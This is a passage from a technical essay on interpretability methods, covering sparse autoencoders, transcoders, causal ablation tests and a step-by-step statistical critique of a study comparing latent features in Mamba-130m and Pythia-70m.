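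All the models share one random seed, and the intervals cover only the choice of neurons, so the study cannot show how much the scores would vary with retraining. The neurons in the sparse model also fire on only about one token in a thousand on average, while a dense ReLU neuron fires whenever its input is positive, which is usually far more often. A description based on the strongest examples may fail on the weak ones. Korznikov and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling active examples in proportion to their strength. One could check what remains of it by rescoring with only the strongest 0.1% of each dense neuron's activations counted as active.

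Sparsity worsened prediction only slightly. The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and sparsities, and fitted the loss as $1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$, where *M* is the number of neurons divided by 256 and *K* is the number of active neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide would offset this increase.

The neurons also affect the model's output. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, the model keeps 95% of that probability. Setting only those 11 to zero leaves about 20% of it, whereas setting 11 random neurons to zero changes almost nothing. On 15 of the 16 prompts tested, 50 neurons or fewer reproduced 95% of the full model's probability, with a median of 12.

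To see how a dense MLP might hold the same information, the researchers trained one with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse MLP in the middle layer. About 20 dense neurons carried 80% of what each sparse neuron contributed, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", time expressions and the word "again". The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing in a compressed model, though here the researchers imposed the compression.

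### Transcoders, and neurons as ground truth

With the Sparse Transformer, researchers can also check an SAE against a known answer. Each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, so a perfect dictionary would contain exactly those vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer's MLP output and compared them with transcoders.

A transcoder has the form of an SAE, but it learns to imitate a component instead of rebuilding its output. If *x* enters the MLP and *y* leaves it, the transcoder predicts

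$$\hat y=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}}.$$

A transcoder latent therefore links a pattern in the MLP's input *x* to the vector the MLP outputs in response, while an SAE trained on the same output never receives *x*.

For each true neuron vector, the researchers found the most similar learned direction and averaged the cosines. In the main experiment the SAE decoders averaged 0.465 and the transcoders 0.709. The order was the same with other settings, each with three seeds:

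| Sparsity rule | SAE decoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, *k* = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, *k* = 8 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, *k* = 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, *k* = 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

By chance, the best match among 8,192 unrelated directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24. A direction with a cosine of 0.465 captures only 22% of the true vector's squared length, and one with 0.709 captures 50%. Even with advantages that included the correct dictionary size and *k*, the SAE learned mostly wrong directions while leaving under 4% of the squared error unexplained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same pattern on artificial data with 3,200 features of varying frequency in 100 dimensions. All four SAE variants explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features,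 nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

It is debatable whether the neurons are a fair ground truth. They are the units in which the MLP's weights operate, and the SAE's assumptions hold exactly for the MLP's output. But the TopK rule puts the neurons under the same pressure to be sparse as SAE latents, and a sparse neuron may split a feature or absorb part of a broader one. An SAE that found the broader feature would then score lower for it. The score of 0.866 shows that most of the neurons are easy to describe, but it doesn't show that each represents one feature. The average also gives dead and very rare neurons the same weight as common ones, although an SAE sees few examples of them to learn from.

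The comparison gives transcoders an advantage because the MLP is itself a single sparse layer, which a TopK transcoder with *k* = 8 can copy exactly. The researchers answer that transcoders also did better with sparsity rules that don't match the MLP's. That helps, but every version still imitates a single sparse layer. The MLP in an ordinary transformer is dense, so we don't know that the gap would be as large there.

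I don't think this is a reason to replace SAEs in an audit, because a transcoder covers only one component and cannot show what the residual stream contains. It does suit a modified MLP or a mixture-of-experts layer. In the latter case, the auditor can train it to predict the experts' combined output from their shared input. If the modification is in the MLP, it makes sense to train transcoders on both models in addition to the SAEs, and to match their latents by activation in the usual way.

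### Causal tests in two models

A description predicts when a latent fires, but only an intervention shows whether the model responds to it. The two basic interventions are ablation, which removes a latent's contribution, and steering, which adds more of it. Write *h* for the activation, *z* for the latents' activations and *z*′ for the edited ones. The edit should be

$$h'=h+D(z'-z),$$

which leaves everything the SAE failed to reconstruct in place, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend. Replacing *h* with an edited reconstruction would also delete the reconstruction error. If one model's SAE fits worse, that model would suffer more damage from every edit, and its latents would all look more important.

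The size of the intervention needs a control in each model, because the models may differ in how well they tolerate any disturbance. A suitable procedure is:

1. Ablate the latent on tokens where it fires, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after.
2. On the same tokens, subtract vectors of the same length in other directions. Other latents' decoder directions make a harder control than random ones, which may point where the model's activations hardly vary.
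3. Divide the latent's effect by the median effect of these controls.

| Invented example | Ablating the latent | Median control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.020 | 0.004 | 5 |
| Modified model | 0.008 | 0.001 | 8 |

The latent's raw effect is larger in the baseline, but the modified model is less sensitive to everything, and relative to that overall sensitivity, the latent matters more in the modified model. For steering, the auditor should set the strength as a multiple of the latent's usual activation, stay within the range that occurs in real text, and also measure unrelated abilities. The auditor needs to test several prompts because results can vary widely between them. In one 2026 study of sentiment in Gemma-2-2B that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, the gain was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another.

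If the models share a tokenizer, the auditor can also compare how the interventions change token probabilities. Both models assign probabilities to the same vocabulary, so intervening on two matched latents with the same role should raise and lower the probabilities of the same tokens. Li's error measure for ablations across seeds applies directly to these changes. Comparing pairs of baselines with different seeds shows how much agreement to expect.

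A successful intervention can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit works through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks a concept but nothing later reads it, while the second affects the output but is normally zero. Two prompts give the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An experimenter takes the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and gives the first activation the second one's value along it:

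$$(1,0)+\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)v=(1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, so the output changes, although neither prompt used that coordinate. Checking whether the edited activation resembles any natural one would reveal the problem.

An ablation that has no effect can also mislead, because another part of the model may carry the same information. In the Sparse Transformer, three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction of "mirror", but removing them left the word with 91% of its original probability. Architectures may well differ in how redundant they are. A looped transformer could write a feature again on its next pass, so an auditor should ablate the feature on every pass before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

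### The dispute over usefulness

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had found SAEs disappointing in practical use and decided to give them lower priority. Other work from that year was also discouraging. Wu, Arora and colleagues benchmarked steering methods and found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with sparse probing, where a classifier uses a few latents to detect a known concept. Some of the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank once ordinary probes could combine information from many tokens in a comparable way.

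Results from 2026 have not reversed this for known targets. In CLaS-Bench, a test of steering a model into a chosen language, a direction computed directly from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 84.5, while one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone. The gap is still large, and the simpler method doesn't require training a dictionary.

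Defenders of SAEs mostly argue that these are the wrong tasks. Someone who already knows the concept can label examples and train a probe, so an SAE adds little. An SAE is more useful for proposing concepts that nobody thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who associate this use with Peng and colleagues (2025), recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and using an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of fine-grained latents helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions. Anthropic's audits are an example of such discovery, since the "fake or suspicious content" latent rose to the top of the list without anyone having to name the concept in advance.

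The discovery argument is reasonable but harder to test, because there is no fixed set of things to discover and researchers rarely report failures. The random controls also apply to this argument, since a latent from a frozen SAE can have a convincing description. Finding an interesting latent therefore doesn't by itself establish an interesting fact about the model.

An SAE is most useful at the start of an architecture audit, when nobody knows what the modification has changed. Once the SAE has produced a candidate concept, the auditor can test for it with a linear probe, which is the stronger tool when the concept is known. Suppose a latent for legal citations appears only in the baseline. The auditor can collect passages with and without legal citations, including near misses, and train the same kind of linear probe on each model's activations. If the probe is 97% accurate on the baseline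 and 96% on the modified model, and two baselines with different seeds differ by as much, the modified model has not lost the information. If accuracy on the modified model drops to 70% at every layer, that is much stronger evidence of a loss than an unmatched latent.

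## Checking a published comparison step by step

Readers can apply many of the same checks to other people's results without access to the models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, published in September 2026 by Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, is a good paper to practice on. It compares the state space model Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m and reports that 99.98% of Mamba's latents align with a Pythia latent. Mamba has no attention, so it is the limiting case of a modified transformer. If nearly all features survived the removal of attention, we would expect smaller modifications to have little effect.

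### The study's design and claims

Nagaraj and colleagues asked whether Mamba's fixed-size state makes it discard some concepts or build concepts that a transformer doesn't have. They ran Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia in windows of 1,024 tokens, and passed activations from one layer of each model through an SAE. They counted a latent as on if its activation was above zero. For each Mamba latent, they found the Pythia latent with the highest Jaccard overlap.

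All but three of Mamba's 12,288 latents had a best overlap above 0.35, which the study calls "aligned". Two of the exceptions fell between 0.28 and 0.35, and the third fell below 0.25. Based on these three latents, the study also hypothesizes that Mamba needs special latents for landmarks in a document, such as the "External links" heading near the end of a Wikipedia article, and that Mamba's limited state forces it to merge unrelated formatting patterns into a single latent.

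The study gets several things right. The models share a tokenizer and process the same tokens, and the sample is ten times the size of Wang and colleagues'. The limitations section acknowledges that the two dictionaries differ in size and that this may inflate the alignment. The conclusion is worded less carefully, stating that the findings "establish" that the training data constrain what both architectures represent.

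The search also looks only for Pythia counterparts to Mamba latents, so it would miss Pythia latents with no Mamba counterpart. We would look for those latents to test whether the bottleneck made Mamba discard concepts, and even a perfect score would not rule them out. The researchers had already counted the shared firings for every pair of latents, so searching in the other direction would have taken almost no extra work.

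### Models and dictionaries

| | Mamba-130m | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 512 |
| Layers | 24 | 6 |
| Source of the SAE | Trained for the study | Downloaded |
| Dictionary size | 12,288 | 32,768 |
| Dictionary size divided by width | 16 | 64 |

Mamba is nearly twice as large as Pythia, so a latent found only in Mamba might be due to its size. The study found almost no such latents, so the size difference barely weakens the main claim. Pythia-160M would still have been a better baseline, because it has the same width as Mamba.

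The layers don't quite correspond either. The study describes each as the midpoint of its model, but the layers are numbered from zero, so Pythia's layer 3 is the fourth of six (67% of the depth) and Mamba's layer 12 is the thirteenth of 24 (54%).

The difference in dictionary size matters more. The Pythia dictionary has 2.7 times as many latents as the Mamba dictionary, so each Mamba latent has more candidates for its best match, which tends to raise its score. The two SAEs also come from different teams with different training recipes. Neuronpedia's *1-RES-SM*, a page on the layer-1 SAE from the downloaded release, lists a training context of 128 tokens. If the layer-3 SAE had the same context, seven-eighths of the study's tokens were at positions absent from its training data.

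### The missing statistics

The study does not report L0, activation densities, dead latents or reconstruction quality for either SAE, and it has no seed control.

We can partly fill the gap for Pythia. The downloaded SAE appears to be one of a set that Marks, Karvonen and Mueller describe in the documentation for their training code (copied on Ecosyste.ms). For the layer-3 residual stream, they report an L0 of 68 and 96% of variance explained. Replacing the activations with reconstructions raises the model's loss by 0.58 nats, a large increase. Only 22% of the latents fired on a sample of 8,192 tokens, but that sample is far too small to show that the others are dead.

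We know only that the Mamba SAE had an L1 penalty, and SAEs with an L1 penalty can vary widely in sparsity. In the forum post *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, Marks and Mueller released two earlier sets of SAEs for the MLP outputs of Pythia-70m. The second set had larger dictionaries and three times the penalty. At layer 3, the first set's SAE had an L0 of 175 with 59% of its latents alive, and the second set's had an L0 of 40 with 23% alive.

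None of the 12,288 latents in the Mamba SAE was dead. A dead latent has zero overlap with every other latent, and the lowest best overlap in the study is 0.234. Having no dead latents is unusual enough that the densities would be worth seeing.

### A threshold taken from the same data

All the best overlaps lie between 0.234 and 0.412, and all but three are at least 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues say they derived their categories from this observed range. A threshold of 0.42 would have left no Mamba latents aligned, and one of 0.23 would have made them all aligned. The 99.98% figure therefore mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

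An overlap of 0.35 is also less than the word "aligned" suggests. If two latents have equal density and overlap *J*, the share of each one's firings that coincide with the other's is

$$\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

This gives 52% at the threshold and 58% for the best pair in the study. Even in that pair, over 40% of each latent's firings happen where the other does not fire.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses the same measure on the same layer of Pythia-70m, but calls a latent "shared" only if it scores above 0.5 and "novel" only if it scores below 0.1. By those definitions, none of the Mamba latents would be shared or novel.

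### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose two latents each have activation density *p* and fire independently of each other. They are both active on a share $p^2$ of tokens, and at least one is active on a share $2p-p^2$. Their expected overlap is therefore

$$J_0=\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

| Activation density of both latents | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
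| 30% | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.333 |
| 55% | 0.379 |
| 58% | 0.408 |

At a density of 1%, an overlap of 0.38 is about 75 times the chance level and would be strong evidence of a shared pattern. At a density of 55%, two unrelated latents would produce the same overlap by chance.

Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether two bird species live on the same islands more often than chance would predict. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove the general formula for densities *p* and *q*:

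$$J_0=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}=\frac{1}{\frac1p+\frac1q-1}.$$

They recommend subtracting this value from the observed overlap. For the study's highest overlap, 0.412, the difference is about 0.41 if both latents have a density of 1%, and about 0.03 if both have a density of 55%.

The formula also shows why a best-match search can be misleading here. $J_0$ rises with *q*, so if no Pythia latent were related to a given Mamba latent, the search would tend to pick the densest Pythia latent. In the extreme case, a Pythia latent that fires on every token has an overlap with any Mamba latent equal to that Mamba latent's density.

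A significance test wouldn't help much. With 10 million independent tokens and densities of 55%, the chance overlap would vary between samples by only about 0.0001. Even a trivial association would be highly significant, so it's more useful to look at how far the overlap exceeds chance.

### Whether chance could explain the result

The chance overlap can never exceed the smaller of the two densities. For chance alone to give 12,285 Mamba latents an overlap above 0.35, each of them would have to fire on more than 35% of tokens. The SAE's L0 would then be at least

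$$0.35\times12{,}285\approx4{,}300.$$

An SAE like that would hardly be sparse, and reporting L0 would be enough to rule out the explanation. If L0 were 100, for example, at most about 285 latents could fire on at least 35% of tokens.

Some of the published details fit the chance explanation. None of the Mamba latents is dead, and nearly all the scores fall within a narrow band. There are also no close matches, which is strange because the two models share a tokenizer, so latents that fire on a single token should match very well. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues found that over 30% of the latents in a larger Pythia model had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba latent. Correlation and Jaccard overlap aren't interchangeable, but one would still expect some high Jaccard scores.

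Mendoza-Smith's controls make the result look even odder. When he compared two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m from different seeds, 68% of the latents in one had no match scoring above 0.1 in the other. It would be surprising if SAEs from different architectures matched so much better than SAEs from different seeds. However, he trained his SAEs on only 200,000 tokens, so they may match less closely than well-trained ones would.

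Two other details make it less likely that the overlap is due to chance. One of the L1-trained SAEs in *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* has a large cluster of dense latents. Removing the 2,041 latents with a density above 3.8% lowered its L0 from 175 to just under 40, so their average density was only about 7%, far too low for chance to explain the overlap. Nagaraj and colleagues also describe one of their Mamba latents as firing only on "External links" headings, which suggests that it is sparse. This description is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers usually describe a latent from its strongest activations, while the overlap counts every activation above zero. A latent could respond strongly to those headings and very weakly to half of all tokens.

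Without the densities and a null distribution, we cannot tell from the paper whether the latents are aligned or merely dense. The figure of 99.98% therefore cannot count as evidence that the two models share features, although this doesn't show that the result is an artefact.

### The "junk drawer" latent

The claim that Mamba merges unrelated patterns is based on one pair of latents with an overlap of 0.324. The three examples shown for the Mamba latent are a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and a capitalised piece of Spanish text. Nagaraj and colleagues report that it also fires on times in tables. Its best match in Pythia seems much more consistent, since all three examples are line breaks after "5:00" in a table. They suggest that Mamba lacks the capacity to keep such patterns apart, but present this as a hypothesis.

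Dictionary size is a simpler explanation. The Pythia dictionary has 2.7 times as many latents to divide among a model's features, and feature splitting alone would make those latents narrower. The study argues that a shortage of latents would produce arbitrary mixtures, whereas this mixture consists of formatting patterns. But a small dictionary can also group similar patterns, so the argument doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

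SAEs trained on transformers also have latents that fire on seemingly unrelated text. The comments under *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* describe one from a Pythia-70m SAE with 8,192 latents, which fires on parts of LaTeX formulas, words between the full stops in web addresses and code, and other things that look random. Pythia has attention, so a limited recurrent state cannot be the cause there. Another comment reports that SAEs for Pythia-70m with an L0 above 100 have mostly polysemantic latents, which is another reason to find out the L0 of the Mamba SAE.

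The overlap score also fits poorly with the description of the pair. An overlap of 0.324 means at least 32% of the Mamba latent's firings coincide with firings of the Pythia latent. If the Pythia latent fires only on line breaks after times in tables, those shared firings must all be on such line breaks, and the Mamba latent is less of a mixture than the examples suggest. Otherwise, the Pythia latent also fires elsewhere and is less specific than the study claims. A random sample of firings from each latent, including weak ones, would show which is true.

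### The smallest set of additional runs

The first two steps need no new training:

1. **Report the densities.** The saved activations are enough to calculate L0 and the density of every latent in both SAEs. The researchers should also count how many different Pythia latents serve as best matches. If Pythia's L0 on this text is near 68, fewer than 200 of its latents can be dense enough for chance matches above 0.35. Thousands of different partners would therefore be good evidence against chance.

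2. **Shift one model's windows.** Pair each window of Mamba activations with Pythia activations from a different document, keeping the position within the window the same, and repeat the search. This preserves every density and any effect of position, but breaks the link to the text. If the best overlaps stay near 0.38, the published figure reflects chance. If they fall to about 0.01, the latents really do respond to the same text.

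If the result holds, the next step is to check whether Mamba's features match Pythia's as well as another Pythia's would. Four new SAEs can give a first answer. Two would be trained on Mamba-130m with different SAE seeds, and one on each of two Pythia-160M models that were themselves trained from different seeds. All four SAEs should be trained with the same recipe at the same relative depth, and have 12,288 latents and a similar L0.

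| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Mamba to Mamba | SAE seed |
| Pythia to the other Pythia | Model seed and SAE |
| Each Pythia to Mamba | Architecture, model training and SAE |
| Mamba to each Pythia | The same, in the study's direction |

The claim of shared features gains support if Pythia's latents match Mamba's about as well as they match the other Pythia's. The study matched in the opposite direction, from Mamba to Pythia, and a full control for that would need a second Mamba model, the only item that takes a lot of compute. A fifth SAE, with 32,768 latents for Mamba, would test the "junk drawer" claim. If web addresses, hyphens and times in tables have separate latents in this larger SAE, the mixture came from the small dictionary.

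A small team can easily do the SAE training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs from five seeds on one layer of Pythia-70m, for 500 million tokens each.

### A checklist for readers

1. Identify the question. A claim about missing features needs a search that starts from the baseline's latents, and a claim about new features needs one that starts from the modified model's.
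2. List the differences between the models in size, training data, tokenizer and layer, and work out which way each one pushes the result.
3. Look for dictionary size, L0, densities, dead latents and reconstruction quality, for both SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) is a good example of full reporting. Its results for Pythia-160M give L0, variance explained, agreement between seeds, and the numbers of dead and duplicate latents in a single table.
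4. Calculate the similarity that unrelated latents would have at those densities. If the paper gives no densities, treat a high Jaccard overlap as uninterpreted.
5. Find out where the threshold came from, and how the headline figure changes when it moves.
6. Compare the result with seed controls for both the SAEs and the models. Mendoza-Smith found that 68% of the latents in one of his new SAEs had no match in ordinary ones, which sounds like a large difference until one learns that two ordinary SAEs differ just as much.
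7. When a paper discusses individual latents, check how the researchers chose them, whether the examples include weak activations, and whether a larger dictionary would split them.
8. Read the limitations before the abstract, and check that the conclusion respects them.
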